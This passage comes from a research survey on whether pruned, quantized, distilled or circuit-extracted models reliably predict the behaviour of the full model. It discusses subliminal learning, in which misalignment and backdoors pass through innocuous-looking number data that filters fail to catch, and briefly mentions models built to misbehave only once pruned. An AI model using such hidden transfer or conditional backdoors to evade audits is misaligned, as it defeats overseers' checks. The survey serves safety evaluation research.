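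The pruned model also refused 46 percent of harmless prompts, up from 23 percent, and its general helpfulness score fell from 8.07 to 7.13 out of 10. Part of the safety gain is therefore general caution. The trade-off was better in a 23-billion-parameter model, where unsafe answers fell from 15.8 to 3.8 percent and refusals of harmless prompts rose from 16 to 24 percent. Si and colleagues describe the removed weights as "unsafe tickets", subnetworks responsible for harmful behaviour. The experiment shows that removing a few percent of the weights can greatly change harmful outputs, but it doesn't show that those weights form a separate unsafe network.

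Someone can also deliberately build a model that passes safety tests in its full form and misbehaves once a user prunes it.

### Compressed models and models trained small

A developer who needs a small model can compress a large one or use one trained at that size. *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two options on tests of ethics, privacy, robustness and fairness. Four models with 360 to 500 million parameters averaged between 45 and 52 percent. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 65 percent at full precision and 63 to 64 percent at 4 bits. The comparison is fair on memory, since 1.5 billion weights at 4 bits take up about 0.75 gigabytes and 500 million at 16 bits take up 1 gigabyte. The results don't show that compression beats training from scratch at an equal number of parameters.

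The choice of model also makes compression look better than it otherwise would. Qwen2.5-1.5B has an unusually high fairness score of 72 percent, while the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions score about 30 percent. Quantized copies of those larger models average 55 to 56 percent overall, not far above the best small model. On privacy, SmolLM2-360M scores higher than the quantized Qwen2.5-1.5B.

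Lin and colleagues also found that 4-bit GPTQ lowered Llama-3.2-1B's average score by only 2.4 points. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, the same model's refusal rate fell by 68 points under the same method. The two studies used different tests, since Lin and colleagues did not measure refusals of harmful requests, and their GPTQ copies may also differ.

### From the copy back to the original

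Some figures from the language-model studies can be used to infer the full model's behaviour from its copy, although none of the studies was designed for this. In the pruning study by Rath and Maliakkal, the full Mistral gave at least one stereotyped answer on 3,516 of the 12,148 questions. Pruning half of its weights added about 3,545 questions to this set. Even if pruning removed none, the full model gives a stereotyped answer on at most half of the questions where the pruned copy does. The limit is 68 percent for Phi and 80 percent for Gemma. The overall scores of Phi and Gemma barely changed, but a researcher who found a stereotyped answer in either pruned copy would still have to test the full model on the same question.

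How well a compressed copy's result predicts the full model's can also depend on whether the copy passed or failed. Suppose the full model refuses 95 of 100 harmful prompts, and compression only removes refusals, leaving 40. The full model then refuses every prompt that the copy refuses. But it also refuses 55 of the 60 prompts that the copy answers, so most of the copy's failures don't occur in the original.

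That pattern reverses for harmless prompts. The full Qwen model refused 51 percent of them, while the copy with some layers removed and then retrained without safety examples refused 6 percent, so testing only the pruned copy would have missed the original's most obvious fault.

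## What student models inherit from their teachers

A distilled student, unlike a pruned or quantized copy, may share no weights with its teacher. If it shares none, it can inherit traits only through training on the teacher's outputs.

In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) give the standard loss for a student that sorts inputs into classes:

student loss = α × (loss on the true labels) + (1 − α) × (distillation loss)

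distillation loss = −τ² × sum over classes j of pⱼ log qⱼ

Here pⱼ is the teacher's probability for class j and qⱼ is the student's. Each network divides its class scores by a temperature τ before converting them to probabilities. If the teacher's scores for cat, dog and truck are 4, 2 and 0, its probabilities are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 at τ = 1, and about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19 at τ = 4. A higher temperature gives the student more information about how the teacher ranks the wrong answers. The factor τ² keeps the gradients from shrinking as the temperature rises.

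On each input, the distillation loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Inputs outside the distillation dataset don't affect the loss, so an overparameterized student can match its teacher perfectly on the dataset and still differ elsewhere, like the two-weight student trained only on (1, 1).

### Students that disagree with their teachers

Stanton and colleagues mostly set α to zero, so that the student learned only from the teacher. In many experiments they also gave both networks the same architecture. In those experiments a perfect copy exists, because the student could have the same weights as the teacher.

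Distillation worked as expected on an easy task, where the teacher was a small digit classifier trained on 200 images. After distillation on 60,000 digits and up to 700,000 further images of handwritten characters, teacher and student gave the same answer on over 99 percent of test images. Distillation worked much less well for a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100, where the two networks agreed on less than 80 percent of test images even with the largest distillation dataset. With little distillation data, the student was more accurate than its teacher, which was possible only because it had failed to copy the teacher.

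Agreement also overstates how much a student inherits, since two accurate networks agree whenever both are right. As a control, Stanton and colleagues trained students on the outputs of a second, independently trained teacher. In many cases, these students agreed with the first teacher nearly as often as its own students did.

Part of the problem is optimization. Adding 50,000 synthetic images improved the student's agreement with its teacher on test images but lowered it to 95 percent on the distillation data. With heavily altered images (rotated, flipped and recoloured), agreement on the distillation data was only about 60 percent. Longer training helped little. A smaller ResNet-20 student agreed with its teacher on 79 percent of its training images after 300 passes through the data and on 83 percent after 5,000.

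Stanton and colleagues then started the ResNet-20 student from a mixture of random weights and the teacher's final weights. When the teacher's weights made up a quarter or less of the mixture, training ended in a region with a higher loss. When they made up three eighths, the student reached nearly 100 percent agreement with the teacher. Starting from the teacher's *initial* weights didn't help. The student agreed with the teacher on 77.1 percent of test images, compared with 77.2 percent when it started from random weights.

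Later work also finds that students copy their teachers imperfectly. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025), agreement between student and teacher was always below 100 percent. For language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports only a weak correlation between a student's performance and its agreement with the teacher. A student's good test score is therefore little reason to expect that it shares its teacher's other properties, and the distilled students in the UNICOMP study did score lower on safety than the original models.

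### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Students can also inherit traits that the distillation data does not appear to contain. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the main experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, using this procedure:

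1. Create a teacher by giving a language model a system prompt (instructions that precede the conversation) to love a certain animal.
2. Have the teacher continue thousands of short number sequences.
3. Discard every answer that contains anything but correctly formatted numbers.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the system prompt.
5. Ask this student for its favourite animal.

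A control student learns from numbers that the same model produced without the special prompt. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, with a teacher prompted to favour cats. The original model named the cat in 3.1 percent of its answers, the control student in 2.9 percent, and the prompted teacher's student in 91.1 percent.

Cloud and colleagues also found the effect when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning instead of numbers, and when the trait was misalignment, a general tendency toward harmful behaviour. The effect appeared mainly when the teacher and student came from the same base model.

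Filtering for suspicious content does not prevent this, because the individual answers look normal. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish numbers generated by a teacher with a preference for pandas from control numbers. It scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, though a stronger detector might do better.

Part of the signal can lie in how often each number occurs. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, replaced a teacher's numbers with random draws that had the same frequencies but no meaningful order. This kept 40 to 92 percent of the effect in small Pythia models but only 5 to 36 percent in OLMo models, so the order of the numbers, or their relation to the prompt, must matter more in OLMo.

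### The theorem about shared starting weights

Cloud and colleagues proved that a student with the same starting weights as its teacher tends to move in the teacher's direction, whatever inputs it trains on. Kitkana and Arora (2026) explain in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* that the proof assumes a single small gradient step.

The argument is short if the student minimizes squared error. Let Δ be the change that one step of training made to the teacher's weights, and let J be the table of slopes of the student's outputs on the distillation inputs. Since both networks started from the same weights, the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about JΔ. A gradient step of size η to reduce this difference changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ. The inner product of this change with the teacher's is

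Δᵀ(ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

To first order, the student therefore never moves away from the teacher. The teacher's change Δ pointed downhill on the loss that taught it the trait, so the student's step also lowers that loss unless JΔ = 0, meaning the teacher's training did not affect its outputs on the distillation inputs. The strength of the effect depends on inner products between gradients on different inputs, which also make up the tangent kernel.

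The two-weight model shows why the shared start matters. Suppose teacher and student both start with weights (0.3, 0.1). Training on the input (1, −1) moves the teacher's weights to (0.5, −0.1) and raises its output on that input from 0.2 to 0.6. The student learns to match the teacher only on the input (1, 0), where the teacher outputs 0.5. This moves the student's weights to (0.5, 0.1), and its output on (1, −1) rises from 0.2 to 0.4 although it never trained on that input.

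A second student starts at (0.9, 0.7), so it also outputs 0.2 on (1, −1). Matching the teacher on (1, 0) moves it to (0.5, 0.7), and its output on (1, −1) falls to −0.2, further from the teacher's 0.6. The exception also occurs in this model. On (1, 1), the teacher outputs 0.4 before and after training, so the first student would learn nothing from that input.

### From one step to many

Real training takes many steps, and the theorem does not guarantee that later steps still go in the right direction. Kitkana and Arora tested this on a digit classifier with ten outputs for the digits and three extra ones with no assigned meaning. They trained the teacher on digits. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher, and they trained it only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise.

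Over 100 runs, the students classified 55 percent of real digits correctly on average, without having trained on any. The gradient for matching the teacher was almost at right angles to the gradient for recognizing digits, with an average cosine of 0.0075, but the two were slightly aligned on 78 percent of steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed the part of each step that also helped with digits, accuracy fell to 10 percent, no better than guessing. The students still matched the extra outputs just as well, so their success on the distillation data did not show whether they had inherited the ability to recognize digits.

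In a similar experiment by Li, Ying and colleagues, students that shared the teacher's initial weights reached 75 percent accuracy, while those with different initial weights reached 9.5 percent. Li, Ying and colleagues also extend the derivation to many steps. They rely on gradients changing slowly in highly overparameterized networks, and on interference between training examples averaging out, which they don't prove.

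Stanton and colleagues found that shared initial weights made no difference, but they tested a different case. Their students trained directly on the task for hundreds of passes, and the test measured agreement on that same task, so starting from the same weights could add little. For a trait unrelated to the task, shared initial weights may be the main way it passes from teacher to student.

### How general the effect is in language models

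Van der Weijden and colleagues confirmed subliminal learning in Qwen2.5-7B but found a weaker effect in Gemma-3-4B and almost none in Ministral-8B. In one Qwen experiment, the control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06 percent of its answers about politicians, while the student of a Trump-favouring teacher did so in about 78 percent. But Qwen students trained on numbers from teachers with a preference for elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did. Training on chess moves also transferred preferences, though generally less well than training on numbers.

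In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose that traits transfer because the system prompt shifts the teacher's internal signals in a roughly constant direction, called a steering vector, and the student learns a similar shift. When they removed this direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, almost nothing transferred. Other models represent the same trait with a different direction, which would explain why numbers from one model have little effect on another.

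Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. In their experiments, the effect was strongest for additions of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. However, Tang and colleagues later produced it in a small Pythia model by training all the weights with plain gradient descent, so LoRA is not necessary in every model.

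Nief and colleagues' finding about prompts matters more for testing. One student was trained under Qwen's default system prompt. Wolves came up in 50 percent of its answers with that prompt but in only 13 percent without it, compared with 9 percent for the original model. An evaluator who omitted the prompt could easily have missed the trait.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the teacher and student must share their initial weights, because otherwise they lack the common structures that link a preference to particular numbers. Tang and colleagues show that this claim is too strong. For each kind of teacher-student pair, the table gives the share of runs in which the student was more likely to name the teacher's animal than any control student was, and the median gain in those runs.

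| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different initial weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer between different models is therefore real but much weaker, especially since the medians exclude unsuccessful runs. Larger models show a similar gap. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on a million number sequences from a Qwen model with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named the cat in 57 to 80 percent of its answers. The Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none of 1,000 answers before training.

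The gap narrows when the student is trained on the teacher's full next-word probabilities instead of its written answers. With this method, Tang and colleagues found transfer in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Because those probabilities include the ones for animal names, some of the transfer may be ordinary distillation. In one test between two sizes of Pythia, almost no transfer remained when they excluded the animal names from the loss.

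The effect extends beyond preferences. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher learned an arbitrary numerical function from 50,000 examples. A student from the same base model, trained only on the teacher's unrelated outputs, could predict 38 percent of the variance in the function's values, compared with 92 percent for the teacher. The paper also reports that students inherited backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only in response to a trigger.

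### Knowledge that a student does not inherit

Developers sometimes try to remove a dangerous capability from a trained model, a process called unlearning. Existing methods mostly suppress the capability, so a short fine-tuning run brings it back. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that a new student model trained on such a model's outputs can lack the suppressed capability.

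Lee and colleagues first tested an ideal case, using one 100-million-parameter model trained on equal amounts of English and Korean text and another with the same architecture trained only on English. They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the English-only model's outputs on both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. When they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the originally bilingual model learned it much faster. A student that started from random weights and was trained on the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

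Lee and colleagues next applied three common unlearning methods to models that could use Korean or do arithmetic, and distilled each resulting model into a randomly initialized student. The students kept the wanted abilities, such as English or addition, and relearned the unwanted ones much more slowly than their teachers. In some cases they relearned them almost as slowly as models that had never been trained on the unwanted material.

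The benefit of distillation depended on how well the teacher had unlearned. One method left the teacher with 62 percent accuracy on addition and subtraction and 6.8 percent on multiplication and division. Another left it with 80 percent and 1.3 percent, and distillation helped more with that method.

Training a student from random weights takes a lot of computation, so Lee and colleagues also tried starting from a damaged copy of the teacher, made by shrinking its weights and adding noise. More damage makes hidden knowledge harder to recover, but the model then needs more training to repair. At its strongest setting, this method matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data while using 60 to 80 percent of the computation.

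### Why an audit of the student can miss what the teacher contains

These results are consistent because a student can inherit properties through its starting weights or through its teacher's outputs. The bilingual model's weights already encoded Korean, and training it to behave like the English-only model did not erase that knowledge. A randomly initialized student starts without that knowledge, and the outputs of a teacher that has unlearned Korean reveal very little of it.

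In the cat experiment, by contrast, the preference is active in the teacher and slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student from the same base model responds to those changes much as the teacher responded to its prompt. Starting the student from random weights weakens this transfer, but Tang and colleagues' results show that it doesn't prevent it completely. Distillation into a new network is therefore better evidence that suppressed knowledge has been removed than that an active preference has been removed.

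Suppose a company distills a large model into a small, randomly initialized one, and auditors study the small one because examining it takes less compute. They fine-tune it briefly on questions about making a pathogen and find that it learns slowly. This is good evidence that the student lacks the knowledge, but the teacher may still have it and recover it within a few steps. To find out, the auditors would have to run the same test on the teacher.

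Even a student that shares the teacher's starting weights can appear not to have a trait the teacher has, as the failures in Ministral and the dependence on prompts show. Finding a trait in the student is therefore more informative than finding none. If a student strongly prefers cats and a matched control does not, the teacher probably contributed to the preference.

### Models trained to reason more briefly

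Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. This takes a lot of compute, so developers use distillation and other methods to shorten the chain. In *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared models with shortened reasoning to their originals. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B, in percent. Higher is better in every column except the one for harmful tasks.

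| Version | Safe responses to harmful prompts | Harmful tasks completed | Multilingual test | Unanswerable questions recognized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.8 | 55.5 | 65.9 | 75.8 |
| L1-Exact | 58.8 | 61.7 | 68.2 | 79.0 |
| L1-Max | 58.0 | 61.3 | 67.2 | 76.2 |
| Told to be concise | 63.0 | 52.0 | 69.0 | 73.4 |
| TokenSkip | 65.3 | 54.3 | 60.3 | 75.0 |
| DPO with safety in mind | 65.0 | 55.4 | 65.6 | 75.0 |

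Zeng and colleagues classify L1 as distillation based on reinforcement learning. L1 improved the multilingual score but lowered the share of safe responses by about 10 points. Telling the model to "Be concise" also lowered that share, by 5.8 points, without changing any weights, so some of L1's drop in safety may come from shorter reasoning. The drops of 3 to 4 points for the last two methods could be due to chance, since the test used 400 harmful prompts.

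The effects vary with the original model. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, L1-Exact barely changed the share of safe responses, but recognition of unanswerable questions fell from 51.0 to 34.6 percent. DPO trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and Zeng and colleagues designed their version to preserve safety. Their version raised the share of safe responses from 71.5 to 82.2 percent on an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, so shortening a model's reasoning does not have to make it less safe.

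Zeng and colleagues also combine each result with the reduction in length into a score, where anything above 1 counts as a net benefit. One version of QwQ-32B-Preview with shortened reasoning scores 1.02 on safety, although its safe responses fell from 64.2 to 54.2 percent. The score is above 1 only because the reasoning is about half as long, and shorter reasoning doesn't make the extra unsafe answers less harmful.

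### Relying on another model's assessment under the EU code

The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* lets companies skip independent external evaluation for a "similarly safe or safer" model. Two of the conditions are relevant to these experiments: the model must score no higher than its reference model on relevant benchmarks, within a small margin, and the company must know of no difference that could raise the risk. According to the European Commission, the chapter applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models. It would not cover the small students in these experiments, but it might cover a distilled or shortened version of a leading model.

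The benchmark condition could catch some unsafe versions, but partly by luck. Six of the models that Zeng and colleagues tested lost at least 7 points in safe responses to harmful prompts, and all six scored higher than their originals on the multilingual test. None of the six would qualify if a company counted that test as relevant, but they might if it chose only benchmarks of dangerous capabilities.

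The condition on known differences depends on what the company has looked for. A company that distilled a model from filtered number sequences could inspect the data, find nothing wrong and know of no difference, even if the student had acquired an unwanted trait. By contrast, the developer of Lee and colleagues' bilingual model would know that it had once learned Korean, even though it would pass any benchmark that compared only its outputs with those of the English-only model.

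If the hidden capability were dangerous, that history should count as a difference that raises the risk, especially if the company plans to release the weights, because anyone could then fine-tune the model. The company could measure the difference by briefly fine-tuning both models on the unwanted task and comparing how fast they learn it.

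## Circuits cut out of trained networks: do they predict the whole?

Researchers who want to explain a trained network often look for a circuit, a small part of it said to produce one behaviour. Unlike a lottery ticket, a circuit keeps the network's trained weights, so extracting one amounts to pruning for a single task, without retraining.

The most studied circuit performs indirect object identification in GPT-2. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the model should continue with "Mary". Researchers found that a small set of attention heads produces most of this behavior. Such a circuit is much easier to study than the whole model, but studying it is useful only if its behavior predicts the whole model's.

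### How researchers extract a circuit

Researchers first describe the network as a graph. The nodes can be attention heads, whole layers or single neurons, and the edges are the connections that carry one node's output to another. An algorithm then chooses a mask. Some algorithms remove one edge at a time and put it back if the output changes too much. Others learn the mask by gradient descent, as Zhang (2026) does in *Sparse but Not Simpler* for image classifiers. Each node i has a score mᵢ, and the mask keeps the node if its score is positive. The network's weights stay fixed while training adjusts the scores to minimize

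mismatch with the full model's decisions + λ × sum over nodes of σ(mᵢ)

The function σ rises from 0 to 1, so the sum roughly counts the nodes kept, and λ sets the price of keeping one.

The remaining nodes still take inputs from the removed ones, so researchers have to replace the removed nodes' activations. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses each node's average activation over a reference dataset, and resample ablation uses its activation on a different input.

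The choice between mean and zero ablation matters even in the two-weight model 0.6·x1 + 0.4·x2. Suppose x2 equals 1 throughout the reference data and the circuit keeps only x1. With mean ablation, the circuit computes 0.6·x1 + 0.4, which matches the full model on that data. With zero ablation, it computes 0.6·x1, which is always 0.4 too low on the same data. Mean ablation preserves whatever is constant across the reference data, so it can hide the model's dependence on x2. On the input (1, −1), the full model outputs 0.2 and the mean-ablated circuit outputs 1.

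### Sufficiency, necessity and faithfulness

A circuit is sufficient if it still does the task when everything outside it is ablated, and necessary if the network fails at the task when the circuit is ablated. Faithfulness measures how closely the circuit reproduces the full model's outputs, including its mistakes, so a circuit that answers every question correctly is unfaithful to a model that gets a tenth of them wrong.

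Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned these ideas into three strict statistical tests. The circuit and the full model should be equally likely to outperform each other on a random example. Ablating the circuit should leave a network whose performance is unrelated to the full model's. The circuit should contain no superfluous edges. Two circuits hard-coded into small models passed all three. Of four circuits discovered in trained models, one passed two tests, one passed one, and two, including the GPT-2 name circuit, passed none. All four still did far better than random parts of the network.

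Scores also depend heavily on the ablation method. The original paper on the name circuit reported that it recovers 87 percent of the gap between GPT-2's scores for the right and wrong names. That paper defined the circuit by its edges but mean-ablated whole nodes. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) ablated edges instead, and the median rose well above 100 percent. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation. Scores also varied widely between prompts, so a circuit can match the model on average and be wrong about many individual cases.

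Miller and colleagues conclude that the type of ablation partly defines the circuit's task. Zero ablation removes the information that a name should come next, so the circuit must include the parts that supply it. Mean ablation over similar sentences keeps that information, so the circuit only has to determine which name comes next.

Zero ablation can be a misleading test of whether neurons are necessary for a task. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected twelve neurons in a small Qwen model that answered ten questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27 percent, while zeroing twelve random neurons did almost nothing, so by the usual standard the selected neurons matter for the task. But replacing their activations with those from other capital questions changed the preference by at most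 about 1 percent. The model needed a nearly constant signal from these neurons, and there was no evidence that the signal carried information about the particular country.

A circuit can also be necessary without being specific to its task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks in five language models. When the circuits consisted of attention heads and whole layers, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points more than ablating another task's circuit. A second extraction method gave a difference of 5.4 points. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific, but they varied from one example to the next. Typically, only about 4 percent of the neurons in an example's circuit appeared in the circuits for at least half the task's examples.

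### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

All of these scores come from inputs like those used to choose the circuit. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested simplified models on other kinds of input in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They simplified single attention heads instead of extracting whole circuits, but in both cases the researcher studies a reduced model and hopes that it predicts the original.

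The models were two-layer transformers trained on 200,000 strings of correctly nested brackets, such as ([]){}, with 20 bracket types and up to ten levels of nesting. To predict a closing bracket, a model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. Its first layer computes the nesting depth at each position, and its second layer uses the depth to find that bracket. The models were perfect on new strings whose pattern of opening and closing had occurred in training, nearly perfect on strings with unseen patterns, and about 75 percent accurate on strings with deeper nesting.

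An attention head compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each earlier one. Friedman and colleagues recorded the second layer's queries and keys on 1,000 training strings and kept only the directions in which they varied most. With only four dimensions left, the simplified model made the same prediction as the original on nearly 100 percent of strings with familiar structures. On unseen structures, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified model's predictions differed considerably from it.

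The discarded directions seem to explain the failure. The strongest directions carry coarse information, such as whether the depth is odd or even, which is usually enough to find the right bracket in a familiar string. Unfamiliar strings need finer distinctions, which account for little of the variation in the training data. Even an eight-dimensional version did poorly at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded.

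A different simplification erred in the opposite direction. The original head spreads its attention over several positions, and Friedman and colleagues made it attend only to the highest-scoring one. The simplified model matched the original on familiar and unseen structures but was slightly more accurate on deeper nesting. The original sometimes gave the right bracket the most attention and still failed because the other positions received too much.

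A reduced model can make the full one look less capable or more reliable than it is. If the reduced model fails on a new kind of dangerous task, researchers might wrongly conclude that the full model would fail too. The full model may also break a safety rule in new situations where the reduced model follows it perfectly. A fixed safety margin in one direction would not cover both mistakes.

The first kind of gap also appeared in larger, four-layer models trained on Java functions to predict the next character of code. After simplification, their predictions matched the originals' less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest for the most rule-like predictions, such as closing a bracket or repeating a name from earlier in the function. In the worst case for repeated names, simplifying a single attention head reduced the match rate to 75 percent on Java and 61 percent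 on unseen languages. Deeper nesting in Java produced no clear gap, perhaps because human-written code contains other clues to the right bracket. The test counted only characters that the original predicted correctly, so it could not detect a simplified model that did better.

Masks can also select a circuit that follows a different rule from the full model. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) extracted circuits from language models trained to have mostly zero weights, an approach that Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. The task was to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people in a sentence. Drori fitted the masks only on sentences about a man and a woman, where choosing the pronoun opposite to the second person's gender also gives the right answer. Many of the resulting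 circuits used that wrong rule and failed almost completely when both people had the same gender, while the full model still gave the right word an average probability of 81 percent.

### Modular weights in pruned networks

Pruning a whole network might make its circuits easier to find. If pruning left groups of neurons with few connections between the groups, researchers could study one group at a time.

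Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, measured this by dividing a network's neurons into twelve groups and calculating

cut = sum over groups of (weight of connections leaving the group ÷ total weight of connections attached to its neurons)

A low cut means the network divides cleanly. Any sparse network is fairly easy to divide, so each network was compared with 50 copies whose weights had been shuffled within each layer. Fully connected networks pruned to 90 percent sparsity were usually more modular than their shuffled copies, but pruning did not have this effect in small convolutional networks. In an earlier paper from the same group, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), pruned networks were often more modular than all 320 of their shuffled copies, but five of the ten networks trained on CIFAR-10 were less modular than all of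 theirs.

These measurements use only the weights. To test whether modular weights also mean simpler computation, Zhang used DeiT-III, a vision transformer that sorts photographs into a thousand classes. Zhang pruned it with Wanda, retrained it, and extracted a circuit for each of 100 classes, such as American alligator. Each circuit had to reproduce the model's decision about whether a picture belonged to its class. The modularity gap in the table is the average cut of the shuffled copies minus the network's own cut, so a higher value means more modular weights.

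| Measure | Dense | Dense, finetuned | 70% pruned | 90% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modularity gap | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| Circuit size, share of nodes | 15.0% | – | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| How well single units separate a class (0.5 to 1) | 0.853 | 0.773 | 0.791 | 0.774 |

After pruning, the weights were two to four times as modular, but the circuits were slightly larger. The pruned circuits contained about 3 and 9 times fewer weights than the dense ones only because pruning had removed weights throughout the network. Circuits for different classes shared at least as many of their nodes as they had before pruning.

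This comparison is more reliable than a simple count because it includes controls, such as a finetuned dense model that received the same retraining as the pruned models but was not pruned. Retraining alone lowered the class specificity of single units (bottom row) more than retraining and pruning together did, so without this control, the drop could be mistaken for an effect of pruning. In a separate comparison, retraining enlarged the circuits by 0.24 points, and pruning to 70 percent added another 0.58.

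Each circuit had to reproduce its model's decisions rather than the true labels. Otherwise, the search would reward a circuit for correcting the model's mistakes.

Another control concerns layer normalization. Removing nodes shrinks the total signal, and normalization then amplifies what is left, so a few nodes can have the effect of many. Drori found that preventing this amplification made circuits in language models much larger. Zhang limited the amplification by never letting a normalization step divide by less than it would in the full model. Without this limit, the pruned models' circuits could look smaller than the dense model's.

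Finally, a less faithful circuit can be smaller, so Zhang trimmed each class's circuits until they all matched their own models equally well. Zhang measured the match with Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The average target was 0.69, so the circuits still failed to reproduce some of their models' decisions.

The result covers one kind of pruning in two related vision transformers, and the measured differences between pruned and dense models still depend on the search. On 20 classes, changing only the order of the training images increased the difference for one pruned model from 1.46 to 6.1 points.

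### A restoration test

If a circuit contains what the model needs to recognize a class, pruning should damage recognition of that class mainly by removing weights inside the circuit. To test this, Zhang pruned 70 percent of the dense model's weights in one step, without retraining, then restored only the removed weights that connected nodes in one class's dense circuit. This reversed 93 percent of the damage from Wanda pruning and 81 percent from magnitude pruning, measured by the drop in log probability of the correct class. Pruning had lowered accuracy on alligators from 92 to 48 percent, and restoring the alligator circuit returned it to 92 percent.

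Restoring almost any weights might help, so Zhang also restored the same number of weights from other classes' circuits and from random sets of nodes. Another control restored weights from outside the circuit that were in the same layers and had similar pruning scores. None of these controls reversed more than 42 percent of the damage, while weights chosen by the best of five measures of importance for the class reversed about 65 percent.

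This is stronger evidence than the usual sufficiency test because the mask was learned on the dense model, without using the pruned network, and still picked out weights that mattered in a different experiment. Classes with larger circuits in the dense model also tended to lose more accuracy in the retrained models with 90 percent of their weights removed (rank correlation of about 0.4), so circuit size in the full network partly predicted which classes pruning would harm.

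### Different circuits for the same behaviour

Passing the restoration test doesn't show that a circuit is the only one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for alternatives in networks small enough to try every possibility. One network, with two hidden layers of three units, computed whether exactly one of its two inputs was true. It contained 85 circuits that could each do this perfectly alone, and these had an average of more than 500 consistent readings each of their units as logic gates.

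The problem was worse in networks with more spare capacity. The median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to about 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Training one network on several logic functions at once reduced the number, presumably because it left fewer spare units.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026, *All Circuits Lead to Rome*) searched GPT-2 for a circuit for the name task, then searched again with a penalty for reusing edges from the first circuit. Both circuits chose the right name every time with everything else set to zero. They had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96, about twice as many as two random sets of those sizes would. Even without the penalty, the circuits found by 20 searches from different random starts had only 20 edges in common.

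Chen and colleagues offer an explanation that resembles the subset-sum proof for untrained lottery tickets. A transformer's components add their outputs together, so with thousands of edges, many different subsets of them add up to nearly the same total.

Some of these circuits may reflect the search method more than the network. Drori searched for a mask that would make a model follow a nonsensical rule, continuing a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. About 30 nodes did this with more than 95 percent accuracy, compared with about 10 for choosing the right pronoun. A mask can therefore produce behaviour that the full model doesn't have, so a circuit's ability to do a task doesn't prove that the full model does it the same way.

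The circuits vary less when they have to meet a stricter target. Chen and colleagues used another search method on the name task and found that the two least similar circuits overlapped by 6 percent when circuits only had to choose the right name, and by 34 percent when they had to match the full model's probabilities for every possible next word.

Circuits that look different may also do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a copying task, using common words in some searches and rare words in others. The circuits had different edges, but those found with rare words also worked on common words, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most word groups recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. The tests were capable of detecting a difference, since they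 found one in small models trained to follow two separate rules.

This agreement was visible only when the researchers kept exactly the edges the search had selected. Many studies instead keep every outgoing connection of each selected component, which raised measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

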